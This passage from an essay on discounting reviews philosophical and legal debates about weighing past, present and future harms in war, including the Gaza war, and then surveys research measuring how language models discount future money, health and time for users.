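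McMahan supports this view with a variation on the trolley problem. A bystander pulls a switch to divert a trolley from five people, but the switch malfunctions and kills two others, while the trolley continues towards the five. She repairs the switch and can now divert the trolley, killing one person on the other track. If killing two to save five is permissible but killing three is not, then under the Quota View she may not pull the switch again, because she would then have killed three. Yet if a second bystander arrived and pulled the repaired switch, nobody would hold the first two deaths against him. McMahan sees no reason why the first bystander should be forbidden to do the same. Similarly, if a different state could permissibly start a new war that would stop the massacre but take 500 lives, the original state may continue its own war if doing so would stop the massacre and take 500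 more lives.

He accepts that the war as a whole will then have been disproportionate, since it will have killed 1,500 people to save 5,000. But the war was already disproportionate when it had killed 1,000 and saved nobody, and stopping then wouldn't have changed that.

One objection is that a government could keep resetting the count and kill without limit. McMahan replies that, in practice, repeated mistakes are evidence of incompetence or bias, so each failure should reduce our trust in the next forecast. For example, if the government's last two forecasts were each half the true toll, we should read a new forecast of 600 deaths as about 1,200, which is over the limit.

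He also thinks the objection fails in principle. Suppose a government may spend at most $1 million to save a life, and each attempt costs a penny and has a 99.99% chance of success. Through bad luck, the first 10 billion attempts have failed, at a total cost of $100 million. If the chance of success is still 99.99%, the government should spend another penny.

The more troubling objection is that a government could know its war is justified only if it kills fewer than 1,000 people, yet already be preparing to kill more if its forecast proves wrong. McMahan concedes that he can't entirely avoid this problem, though he compares such a government to a switch operator who sensibly learns to repair the switch in case it fails. The comparison is less reassuring for war, because the switch had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, while governments regularly misjudge wars.

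McMahan allows one exception to the rule that the past doesn't count. If soldiers died for a just cause, achieving it may partly redeem their deaths by giving them more meaning, and he thinks this can be an additional reason to keep fighting. But it can justify only some further harm to enemy fighters who are responsible for those deaths or stand in the way of the cause. It has little or no weight against harm to innocent people, and a government may not compel its surviving soldiers to risk their lives to redeem the dead. He finds this result puzzling, because theorists usually assume that any aim worth killing soldiers for is also worth some harm to civilians. The exception also makes starting a war harder to justify, since each loss could become a reason to incur more.

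Fabre (2014) separates the ethics of ending a war from the ethics of starting one. A state that began a just war may have a duty to seek peace before it has achieved its aims, and a state that began an unjust war may become justified in continuing it.

A forward-looking test is compatible with any discount rate. The government in the example can ignore the 1,000 people it has already killed whether it gives a death in 30 years full weight or almost none. An AI advisor that ignores past losses therefore still needs a way to compare near and distant effects.

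### "Concrete and direct" advantage

International law has its own test for individual attacks. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty has 175 states parties. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

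The proportionality test depends on what the attacker expects beforehand, so an unexpectedly high death toll doesn't by itself make an attack unlawful. The test compares civilian harm only with military advantage, which leaves out many of the political and moral benefits that philosophers consider. The treaty doesn't specify what ratio of civilian harm to military advantage is excessive.

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty, "concrete and direct" means that the advantage must be "substantial and relatively close", and an attacker should disregard advantages that would appear only in the long term. On this reading, the law comes close to setting a time limit on which benefits count.

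The Lieber Institute's *Application of the Principle of Military Advantage in Determining Proportionality* (2024), by the lawyer Jeffrey Lovitky, argues that this reading does not reflect customary law. Lovitky imagines an attack on one section of a 350-mile tunnel network, as part of a long operation against the whole network. The military advantage can justify few civilian deaths if only that section counts, but more if the whole operation does.

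He cites several authorities for a broader reading:

- Many states count the advantage expected from an attack as a whole, and not just from its separate parts.
- The US Defense Department's manual allows commanders to consider the entire war strategy.
- The 1998 Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, refers to the "overall" military advantage. The court's guidance adds that the advantage may be distant in time or place from the target.
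- The Red Cross's own later study of customary law accepts that an advantage can be felt over a lengthy period and still count.

This is good evidence that the commentary's exclusion of long-term advantages is not settled law. But some of these authorities address how much of a campaign to count more than how far ahead to look. Ten attacks on the same morning can form one operation whose benefits all come soon, whereas counting benefits to the entire war strategy could include effects years away.

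Counting the whole operation's benefits also requires counting all of its victims. Suppose destroying the network takes 100 attacks that will each kill 30 civilians. A commander who weighs the value of destroying the whole network against 30 deaths has left out the other 2,970. Lovitky recommends comparing the total expected losses with the total expected advantage, but warns that both become harder to estimate as the operation gets larger.

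### Delayed civilian harm

Attacks can also kill civilians long after the explosion. If a strike on a power station stops the pumps that supply clean water, people may die of disease over the following months. Lawyers call such consequences *reverberating effects*, and they disagree about which of them an attacker must count.

The Red Cross holds that an attacker must count indirect harms to civilians that are reasonably foreseeable, a view that Isabel Robinson and Ellen Nohle defended in a 2016 article in its journal. The wording of Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I gives this view some support, because the military advantage must be "concrete and direct" while the civilian harm need only be expected. In a political declaration adopted in Dublin in 2022, more than 80 states also committed to taking account of indirect effects on civilians that they can reasonably foresee.

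The US Defense Department's manual has a narrower rule, which requires commanders to consider immediate or direct harms. It gives the example of patients who would die soon after an attack because their hospital lost power. Commanders need not consider more remote harms, such as job losses when a tank factory is destroyed. One argument for a narrow rule is that commanders can't trace every chain of consequences, especially when later deaths depend on whether the enemy repairs the damage. This argument is weak where the chain is short and familiar. For example, engineers can often predict how a power failure will affect a city's water supply.

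If the 1987 commentary is right about benefits and the Red Cross is right about reverberating effects, late benefits don't count but late harms do. No single discount rate can reproduce this combination. Suppose a strike will kill 5 civilians now and 40 in a year's time, and its military advantage is worth 10 units now and another 100 in a year. Let *w* be the weight of an effect one year away:

discounted harm = 5 + 40w

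discounted advantage = 10 + 100w

The combined legal rule would compare 45 deaths with 10 units of advantage. No single weight w on later effects gives both figures, because counting all 45 deaths requires w = 1 and counting only 10 units of advantage requires w = 0. An AI advisor that represented the rule as a very high discount rate would correctly ignore the later advantage, but it would also ignore the 40 later deaths.

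Uncertainty could explain part of this difference, since a military gain next year may depend on what the enemy does before then. But if uncertainty were the only reason, a well-supported forecast of a later gain would count as much as an equally well-supported forecast of later deaths. A better defence of excluding remote gains is that the people who forecast them want to win the war. Commanders can always hope that an attack will shorten the war, and civilians on the other side can't challenge the estimate beforehand. Excluding remote gains protects those civilians from self-serving optimism, though it will sometimes prohibit an attack that would have saved lives overall.

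Lovitky's broader reading largely removes this inequality between benefits and harms, because it lets a commander count the later advantage too, as long as she has good grounds for expecting it.

### Discounting in long wars

Some philosophers have considered applying a discount rate directly to war. In *Forever Wars*, Rodin (2023) argues that wars in which neither side has a foreseeable path to victory are not necessarily disproportionate, but that errors in assessing their costs and benefits compound over time. For example, if a forecast of yearly deaths could be off by 10%, and the error grew at that rate each year, the true figure after 20 years could be nearly seven times the forecast.

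Rodin then considers the possibility that later goods are worth less than present ones, as in finance. He concludes that discounting would significantly affect whether long wars are permissible. It would also give armies a reason to prefer weapons that bring an immediate strategic advantage and whose harm to civilians often comes much later.

Two invented cases show how large these effects could be. In the first, a war kills 100 innocent people a year for 20 years and then prevents 1,000 deaths a year for the next 20. Without discounting, it saves 10 lives for each one it takes. In the second, an army chooses between two weapons that are equally useful today. Weapon A will kill 10 civilians immediately, while Weapon B will leave unexploded bomblets that will kill 30 civilians in 40 years.

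| Discount rate | Long war: lives saved per life taken | Weapon B: discounted deaths (weapon A: 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 30 |
| 1.5% | 7.4 | 16.5 |
| 3% | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| 7% | 2.6 | 2.0 |

If a war must save five lives for each one it takes, this war is permissible at a discount rate of 3% and impermissible at 7%. The higher rate may appeal to someone who distrusts promises of distant peace, but at any rate above about 2.8%, weapon B looks better than weapon A, even though B kills three times as many people. A principal who uses a high rate to restrain long wars must also give less weight to delayed killing.

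The usual reasons for discounting do little to justify choosing weapon B. The growth term doesn't apply to deaths, just as it doesn't apply to injuries. Mine-clearance teams might remove some of the bomblets, but they would have to prevent more than two-thirds of the deaths for B to be the less deadly choice. The remaining reason is pure time preference, but 2.8% is far above the median of 0.5% in the survey by Drupp and colleagues. Lloyd's bunker case also gives B little support, since it is about rescue, not killing.

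Many governments have rejected this preference for delayed harm. They banned anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, largely because these weapons keep killing civilians after wars end. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. A government could defend that decision by arguing that mines would prevent a far greater harm soon, without claiming that a child's death in 2065 matters less than one today.

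### Long-term security and the war in Gaza

Philosophers have recently debated long-term benefits in connection with Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In a 2024 article, McMahan judged Israel's war disproportionate and unnecessary. He also considers Hamas's war against Israel unjust.

McMahan's calculation used assumptions he considered very favourable to Israel. He supposed that Israel had killed 24,000 Gazan civilians in the first year, all as a side effect. He also supposed, for the sake of argument, that Israel could justifiably kill five Gazan civilians for each Israeli civilian it saved, because states have special duties to their citizens. This ratio is 25 times as permissive as requiring five lives saved for each one taken. Even so, the war would have had to save 4,800 Israeli civilians. Hamas had killed 695 on 7 October, when Israel's border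 was poorly defended, and he thought there was a negligible chance that it could have killed close to 4,800 in the foreseeable future.

Lucas (2025), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel’s Invasion of Gaza*, objects that this calculation counts only lives saved and neglects longer-term goods such as deterrence, regional stability and the prevention of future atrocities. He also mentions sovereignty, arguing that if Israel had evacuated everyone near the border and Hamas had then merely occupied some of the land, Israel would still have been justified in using force, even if this harmed some innocent Gazans. This example is a good reason to reject a test based on lives alone, but it doesn't establish how many deaths sovereignty can justify.

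Replying in *Israel's War Against Gazans*, McMahan (2025) accepts that such goods count. He explains that he had concentrated on deaths because they are so obviously important. But he objects that the proposed benefits are speculative and too small to outweigh the harm. Deterrence also fades, since enemies who fear the present Israeli government may reassess their options when a more restrained one replaces it. And if longer-term benefits count, so do longer-term harms, including permanent disabilities, the lasting effects of malnutrition on children, and the loss of homes.

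McMahan has changed his view of how well the war deterred Israel's enemies. In 2024 he argued that the case for deterrence had proved wrong, because the war had provoked conflicts with Hezbollah and Iran. In his 2025 reply to the philosopher Daniel Statman, he considers it highly likely that the devastation of Gaza will deter Hezbollah, Iran and Hamas. He still doesn't think this justifies the war. He counts deterring other enemies as a benefit when it results from a legitimate attack that harms civilians as a side effect, but he calls it terrorism when a state uses harm to civilians as its means of deterrence.

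Lucas's own examples weaken the appeal to deterrence as a defence of the whole war. He credits precise Israeli attacks, such as strikes on Hamas and Hezbollah leaders, with restoring deterrence, and he describes them as causing few or no civilian casualties. If such attacks were enough to deter Israel's enemies, the much greater destruction in Gaza was not necessary for that purpose.

The argument over long-term security also depends on how far ahead we look. McMahan puts the number of Israeli civilians killed by Hamas and smaller Palestinian groups between 2008 and 8 October 2023 at under 1,000, or at most about 63 a year. At that rate, a war that prevented every such killing would take about 76 years to save 4,800 people. With a discount rate of 1.5% a year, it would never save the equivalent of 4,800 lives today, because 63 lives a year forever would equal only 4,200. Defenders of the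 war can reply that the past is a poor guide. Statman argued that if Hamas had kept its power after October 7, Israel would have faced a momentous threat from all directions. The disagreement is then mainly about whether that forecast is right, which can't be settled by choosing a discount rate.

The political theorist Michael Walzer doubts that proportionality can settle such disputes. In a 2023 essay that McMahan criticises, he called it a "fool's game" and asked whether the deaths are supposed to be proportional to the value of one rocket site, to overall victory, or to the deterrence of future massacres. He thought he could defend any number of deaths by choosing a large enough goal, and he did not consider such arguments morally serious. McMahan replies that there must be some limit, as the grenade case shows. But Walzer has identified a weakness, because someone who can choose the goal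 and the time horizon after seeing the death toll can make almost any war look proportionate.

The benefit of a war also depends on what would have happened without it. In *A Response to Cassam*, McMahan argues that combat-ready forces stationed at close intervals along the 37-mile border could have prevented almost all of the October 7 massacres. If similar defences would have prevented most future attacks, the war's benefit includes only the lives it saves beyond those the defences would have saved, however many years we count.

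## How patient are language models when they choose?

An AI advisor that compares near and distant effects has to weight them somehow, even if its developer never chose a discount rate. Researchers estimate this weighting from the model's choices, nearly always about money, using methods that economists developed for people.

### From choices to a discount rate

In the basic test, the model must choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Rios-Sialer and colleagues favour this kind of forced choice because it separates preference from effort, attention and planning. For a given delay, the researcher varies the later amount to find the model's *indifference point*, the amount at which it is equally likely to pick either option. The researcher repeats this for other delays and fits a curve to the points, such as an exponential or hyperbolic one.

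Suppose a model takes $100 now over $102.50 in six months, but waits when the later payment is $103. Its indifference point is about $102.75, so a dollar in six months has a weight of 100/102.75, or 0.973. The implied yearly rate is:

(102.75/100)^(12/6) − 1 = 5.6%

Short delays can produce very high yearly discount rates. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes choices between $6 in a week and various sums now. Someone who switches to the immediate payment at $5.75 gives up only 25 cents to avoid a week's wait, but the dataset's formula converts this into a yearly rate of (6/5.75)^52 − 1, or 814%. She may just want to avoid the bother of collecting the money later.

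Growiec and Prettner cite a 2022 meta-analysis of experiments in which adults' average discount rate was about 33% a year, though the estimates varied enormously. Economists typically use about 5% in models of the whole economy. A language model could therefore be much more patient than the average participant in these experiments and still discount the future more heavily than the UK Treasury does.

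These rates summarise a model's choices, whether or not it has preferences in any deeper sense. They mix pure time preference with other reasons for taking the money now, as do the rates economists estimate for people.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Early tests found extreme impatience. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants paid in tokens. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number one to 36 months later. The sooner reward was never immediate, which kept present bias out of the results. The extra tokens amounted to yearly interest of 5% to 200%, and the researchers asked the questions in 22 languages.

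GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and raising the interest rate made no difference. The model did respond to the size of the rewards when both arrived at the same time, so it seems to have compared dates first and amounts only to break a tie, a pattern that no ordinary discount rate describes.

GPT-4's choices depended on the interest offered, but it chose the later reward only 16% of the time. In tests using dollars and English, its implied discount rate was about 119% a year, compared with 4% to 30% in similar studies of people. At that rate, a dollar received in a year is worth 46 cents now. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 chose the later reward 34.5% of the time, but it was still less patient than people.

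These results are now mainly of historical interest. They also come from a model playing a survey participant, not choosing on a user's behalf. Later studies changed both the models and the instructions, so the much lower rates they found can't be attributed entirely to better models.

### What a hyperbolic curve shows

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the shape of models' discount curves. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after delays of one to 60 months. They estimated an indifference point for each delay and compared how well exponential and hyperbolic curves fitted the results. They left models with inconsistent answers out of the main analysis.

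A hyperbolic curve closely matched the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while an exponential curve fitted poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, and the exponential curve fitted them worse. Because hyperbolic discounting gives more weight to distant outcomes than exponential discounting does, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models place considerable weight on future value.

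The conclusion doesn't follow, because the shape of a curve doesn't determine how steep it is. In the hyperbolic formula, 1/(1 + kD), the steepness depends on k:

| Discounting | Weight after 1 year | After 5 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 5% a year | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

As the first two rows show, the argument is right that a hyperbolic curve eventually gives more weight to the future than an exponential curve that starts out equally steep. But a hyperbolic discounter with k at 1 gives far less weight to an outcome in 30 years than an exponential discounter at 5%. The hyperbolic discounter doesn't give more weight until about year 93, and the experiment stopped at five years.

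The poor exponential fit may even be evidence against patience. When k is only 0.05, an exponential curve can match the hyperbolic one to within 0.01 at every delay up to five years, so researchers could hardly distinguish the two in an experiment of this length. The hyperbola's clearly better fit therefore suggests that the weights fell substantially within those five years. To show that a model gives weight to the distant future, researchers would need to report the weights themselves at much longer delays.

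Larger models may also have learned more about how people answer such questions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces one model's explanation of its answers to a similar test. According to the explanation, the model recognised a classic experiment, recalled that people discount hyperbolically, and estimated a plausible switching point. Such explanations are weak evidence of what produced a model's answers. But if this one is accurate, the curve describes the model's estimate of how a typical person would choose, which may be a poor guide to the advice the model would give.

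A more direct test would check whether a model's preference reverses when both payments are delayed by the same amount. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a question of this kind, offering $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. A model that chooses the $110 here, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, has the inconsistency that makes hyperbolic discounting troublesome for an advisor.

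### The EconEvals patience test

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough test on 16 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each model had to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and explain its choice. The later sum rose in small steps, for example from $101 to $120 for the one-year delay. Each model answered every question 20 times, with the order of the options reversed half the time, for a total of 4,800 answers per model.

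Someone with a fixed discount rate would take the $100 if the later sum was below a certain amount and otherwise wait. The researchers found the rate that best matched each model's choices. They measured how far the choices departed from what that rate predicts and subtracted the result from 1 to get a *reliability score*. A score of 1 means a single rate explains every choice.

The implied rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4% a year. Reliability ranged from 0.75 to 0.98, with only Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro below 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher. The table gives the results for seven of the models:

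| Model | Overall rate | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
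| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |

Most of these rates look like returns on savings or investments. Such rates make sense for choosing between two payments, since the user could invest the $100, but they are weak evidence of how a model would treat a later injury. If the rates also applied to injuries, the differences between models would matter a great deal. In the water authority's case, where a treatment injures 10 people now, an advisor would require it to prevent 31 injuries 30 years from now at GPT-5 mini's rate and 255 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

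The one-month delay tended to produce the highest rates. In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, turning down the equivalent of an 80% annual return. Its stated reasons, none of which is pure time preference, were that the user might need the cash, that the payer might default, and that $5 was too little to justify the wait and the trouble of tracking the payment.

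Fish and colleagues suggest that the inconvenience of dealing with a delayed payment could explain the high one-month rates. Suppose a model requires 5% interest a year plus a flat $1 for the inconvenience. Its implied rate will be about 18% at one month, 6% at one year and 5.2% at five years, although its underlying discount rate never changes. GPT-4o's implied rates follow a similar pattern, falling by half between one month and six months and then staying close to 6%. An advisor that adds a flat charge of this kind would seem impatient only about small sums, because $1 is a tiny share of a $10,000 payment.

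The researchers also tested whether models could apply an interest rate chosen by someone else. They told 15 of the models that the user wanted decisions consistent with a stated rate, between 1% and 20%, and offered sums just above and below the correct switching point. Average accuracy ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A model's default rate therefore does not prevent it from using a different one, but the default matters when a principal asks for advice without mentioning a rate, as most people presumably would.

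### Does it matter who the user is?

To test whether small changes in wording affected the results, Fish and colleagues added a user's name to the question. They tried 36 names typical of Black and white American men and women on six models, using a single delay that the paper gives as one month in one place and one year in another. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the implied rates, and the name had no significant effect. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview showed a difference between the groups, a gender gap in the same direction as one found in an international survey of people.

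This is good evidence that the rates are not accidents of wording. But a name provides very little information about someone's finances or plans, so the 97.9% figure doesn't show that models would ignore more useful information about a principal.

A user's country seems to matter much more. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much money a user should receive for accepting a 60-minute delay to an appointment, varying only the country across all 193 United Nations members. The method comes from *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), in which a model decides for a user who has already arrived at the appointment and has no other commitments that day.

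GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, required an average of $6.30 for users in European countries and $1.10 for users in African countries. All five models set the highest average for Europe. These amounts followed income more closely than patience. Average income explained over 80% of the variation between countries for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while survey scores for patience explained less than 30% for every model.

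The price of an hour's wait mostly reflects what else the user could do with the hour, so it is not a discount rate. But the study shows that a model can treat users differently because of one fact about them. Its results were also more sensitive to wording than those of the name test. Mistral-Large-3's averages for the continents ranged from about $9 to $18 under two versions of the question, but a third version produced $25, the highest value allowed, for every country.

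### Reasoning models and financial advice

Other results weaken the case that newer models have consistent discount rates. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They varied the delay and the *premium*, the percentage by which the later reward exceeds the sooner one, and estimated how each affected the chance that a model would wait.

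Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, required a smaller premium for longer delays, like a person who asks for an extra $10 to wait a month but only $5 to wait a year. This is stranger than hyperbolic discounting, in which the yearly rate falls with delay but the total premium still rises. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern of requiring a larger premium for longer delays, though it discounted little over short ones.

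When Qwen3-4B chose between a certain payment and a gamble, it nearly always picked the option with the higher average payout, so it was not simply bad at arithmetic. Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning made models' preferences more consistent in general. A small model that handles risk well could still give incoherent advice about time, so a company choosing one for an advice service would need to test the two separately.

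Attitudes to risk can also affect measured patience. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen altered models' internal activity to make them more willing to take risks, and the models' implied discount rates fell. A model that chooses money now may therefore be avoiding the risk that a later payment never arrives.

A model's choices between two payments may also be a poor guide to the advice it gives in a realistic case. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares language models' recommendations on saving and spending with an economic model of how a person would plan over a lifetime. The recommendations implied unusually high patience. But the paper notes that the advice could instead be paternalistic, with targets set high because people tend to miss them. For example, if clients save only 80% of what an advisor recommends, an advisor who wants them to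 save 10% of their income should recommend 12.5%. Anyone who inferred the advisor's patience from the 12.5% would overestimate it.

### Health, lives and generations

All of these tests concern money or waiting time. No published study appears to have asked language models to weigh injuries or deaths now against a larger number later, or to compare lives saved in different generations.

According to the meta-analysis that Growiec and Prettner cite, people tend to be less patient about health than about money. Models may also discount the two at different rates, so results about money are a poor substitute for results about health.

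Several studies examine how models value lives and health, but without a delay between the harm and the benefit. The largest, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), showed pairs of life stories to about 2,900 Americans and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other details. GPT-5.4's choices correlated with an individual's at 0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned first. Two people's choices correlated at only 0.22, partly because people answered less consistently than the model. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's true preference in 86% of cases without reasoning and 92% with it.

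Reasoning made GPT-5.4 less accurate about some of the human respondents' trade-offs. When it answered directly, it valued a longer life relative to income about 1.4 times as highly as the respondents did, a difference that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it valued longevity about 2.3 times as highly, which is harder to attribute to chance. Telling the model about a respondent's background and attitudes, including their time preferences, didn't meaningfully improve the match.

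This suggests that a model can reflect what people in general want from life. It doesn't measure discounting, because each story describes a whole life that has already ended, and nobody has to accept an injury at 30 to avoid a worse one at 60. The respondents were also choosing for themselves, whereas a water authority decides which other people get hurt.

Mazeika and colleagues compared lives directly, again without a delay. They inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, though they note that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright. A developer who wants to know how a model weighs present and future lives should therefore examine its choices as well as its stated principles.

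In *Right vs. Right* (2024), models favoured the long term in about 84% of moral dilemmas that set short-term interests against long-term ones. The dilemmas didn't vary the delay and the benefit systematically, so the result can't be converted into a discount rate. When the researchers reworded the question, the leading models tested gave the same answer only 60% to 80% of the time.

A model's norms about harm would complicate any test that used injuries. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested strongly endorsed equal concern for everyone but strongly rejected harming some people to help others, more so than the public did. Such a model might reject the water treatment no matter how soon the benefit came. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found similar rigidity in choices about which patient should receive a transplant. Models often did not let one consideration,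 such as having children to care for, offset another, such as a criminal record, even when people would.

A researcher could separate such norms from discounting as an advisor could with the water authority, by asking again with the benefit moved to next year. Suppose a model accepts 10 injuries now only if the treatment prevents at least 40 next year, or at least 53 30 years from now. The increase from 40 to 53 implies a discount rate of about 1% a year. A researcher who asked only about year 30 would compare 53 with 10 and report 5.7%.

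## Can a model take on its principal's time preference?

A model's default discount rate would matter less if the model could reliably use its principal's rate instead. The householder with a private well, for example, is weighing an illness now against a longer one in 30 years. If she tells the advisor that she discounts at 7% a year, it only has to apply that rate. If she mentions only her age, her income and some past decisions, the advisor must infer how patient she is. Either way, it must also keep to that preference, so that its advice doesn't change when she lists the options in a different order or asks again next week. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

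### Applying a stated preference

Applying a numerical discount rate is mostly arithmetic, and the models that Fish and colleagues tested did it well. But few people know their own rate, and most would describe their time preference in words.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki and colleagues tested how 12 models responded to instructions to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Each model was given eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner payment fell from 20 cents to 13 over the eight questions, and the model had to name the first question at which it would rather wait. A model that first chooses to wait when the sooner payment is 19 cents has a discount factor of 0.95 over the three extra weeks.

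Their measure, *manipulability*, is the average discount factor under the future-oriented instruction minus the average under the present-oriented one. The largest possible difference was 0.33 (0.95 minus 0.62). Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction, discounting more steeply under the future-oriented instruction.

The measure captures how far a model moves, but not whether it reaches the right discount rate, since "future-oriented" doesn't specify one. The amounts are also too coarse to detect ordinary differences in patience. Anyone with a yearly discount rate above zero and below 143% would switch at 19 cents, so the test can't distinguish a saver who wants 3% from a borrower who would pay 100%. The abstract mentions a comparison with human decision-makers, but the paper gives no figures for them.

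A principal can also state a deadline. If she needs money within two years for an operation, a payment in 10 years won't help, however patient she is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a payment of $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in 10 years. Many of the prompts also stated a time horizon. When it was one, two or five years, only the six-month payment could arrive in time.

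Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model with 4 billion parameters, chose the payment that would arrive too late 47% to 53% of the time. The split was near even almost entirely because the model usually picked whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the two options, it chose the same payment in at most 6% of cases. Several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the six-month payment 95% to 100% of the time.

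Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeeded by using a crude rule of taking the early payment whenever the horizon was under 10 years. However, the larger payment always arrived in year 10, so a model that reasoned correctly would make the same choices. Researchers would need to vary the delivery date to distinguish the crude rule from correct reasoning. The results at horizons of 20 and 50 years, when both payments arrive in time, are better evidence of a weakness, because the choices of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to depend on the order of the options.

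### Inferring patience from a description

The same researchers gave several models the Kirby questionnaire, a standard test with 27 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The answers are used to estimate k, which sets how steeply the hyperbolic formula discounts, with delay measured in days. They also asked two Qwen models to answer as a heroin patient, because a 1999 study by the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues found that heroin patients discount more steeply than other people.

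| Who answered | k per day | Value today of $100 in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $91 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin patient | 0.0025 | $87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $87 |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin patient | 0.0041 | $80 |
| People without an addiction (1999) | 0.013 | $56 |
| Heroin patients (1999) | 0.025 | $40 |

All the models had a k below 0.005, which means they valued $100 in 60 days at more than $77. By default, they discounted five to eight times less steeply than the people without an addiction. But this was still steep, since valuing $100 in 60 days at $91 is equivalent to a discount rate of about 75% a year, far above the rates that Fish and colleagues found with other questions.

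The heroin persona raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models, compared with a factor of 1.9 between the two groups of people. The models therefore adjusted in the right direction and by roughly the right proportion, but their starting k was too low. In Qwen3-4B's answers as a heroin patient, the later $100 was worth $80, while even people with no addiction valued it at $56. An advisor that relied on this estimate would often recommend waiting when its principal would much rather have the money now.

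Something similar happens with attitudes to risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT, Gemini and Llama models all changed their answers, but by different amounts, when given personas that varied in age, wealth and investing experience. Two AI advisors given the same description of a client could therefore reach different conclusions about that client's tolerance for risk.

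Mazyaki and colleagues also varied the role each model played. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini chose later payments when playing a finance minister and sooner ones when playing a person living through a national disaster. No model adjusted its choices to whether the person lived in Iran, the United States or Europe, and the researchers treat this as a failure to personalise. That seems too harsh, because a country is weak evidence about one person's patience, and any appropriate adjustment may have been too small to detect in one-cent steps. The disaster result is also ambiguous, because a disaster gives someone good reasons to want cash now even if her pure time preference hasn't changed.

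The two reasoning models also made patient choices when instructed only to act as an AI assistant. Because AI advisors usually have this role, their advice may favor waiting when they have no information about the principal.

### Advice for particular clients

Several studies test whether models fit financial advice to the client, but most examine risk tolerance, not patience. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, created 1,000 imaginary clients whose age, income, risk tolerance and investment timeline varied almost independently. They asked four GPT models to choose investments for each client, then measured which facts best predicted the recommendations. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and the timeline for much less. The weight was more evenly spread for GPT-5.4.

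A client's timeline is different from her patience. She may need her savings in three years for a house but be very patient about everything else. Still, if an advisor gives little weight to a date she has written down, there is little reason to expect it to detect subtler signs of how she values the future.

The requests that ordinary people wrote for *AI Financial Advice* contain some of these signs. One respondent asked for ways to go out more and enjoy life, and said they found it hard to justify spending. *AI Financial Advice* adapted this request to a simulated 26-year-old with an after-tax income of $62,223. GPT-5.2 suggested a "fun" account of $300 to $600 a month, but its advice as a whole implied saving $17,845, or 29% of that income. The model clearly responded to the request, but one example can't show whether it would have recommended saving more to someone who sounded more patient.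 Researchers could test this by keeping a client's finances the same and changing only what she says about waiting.

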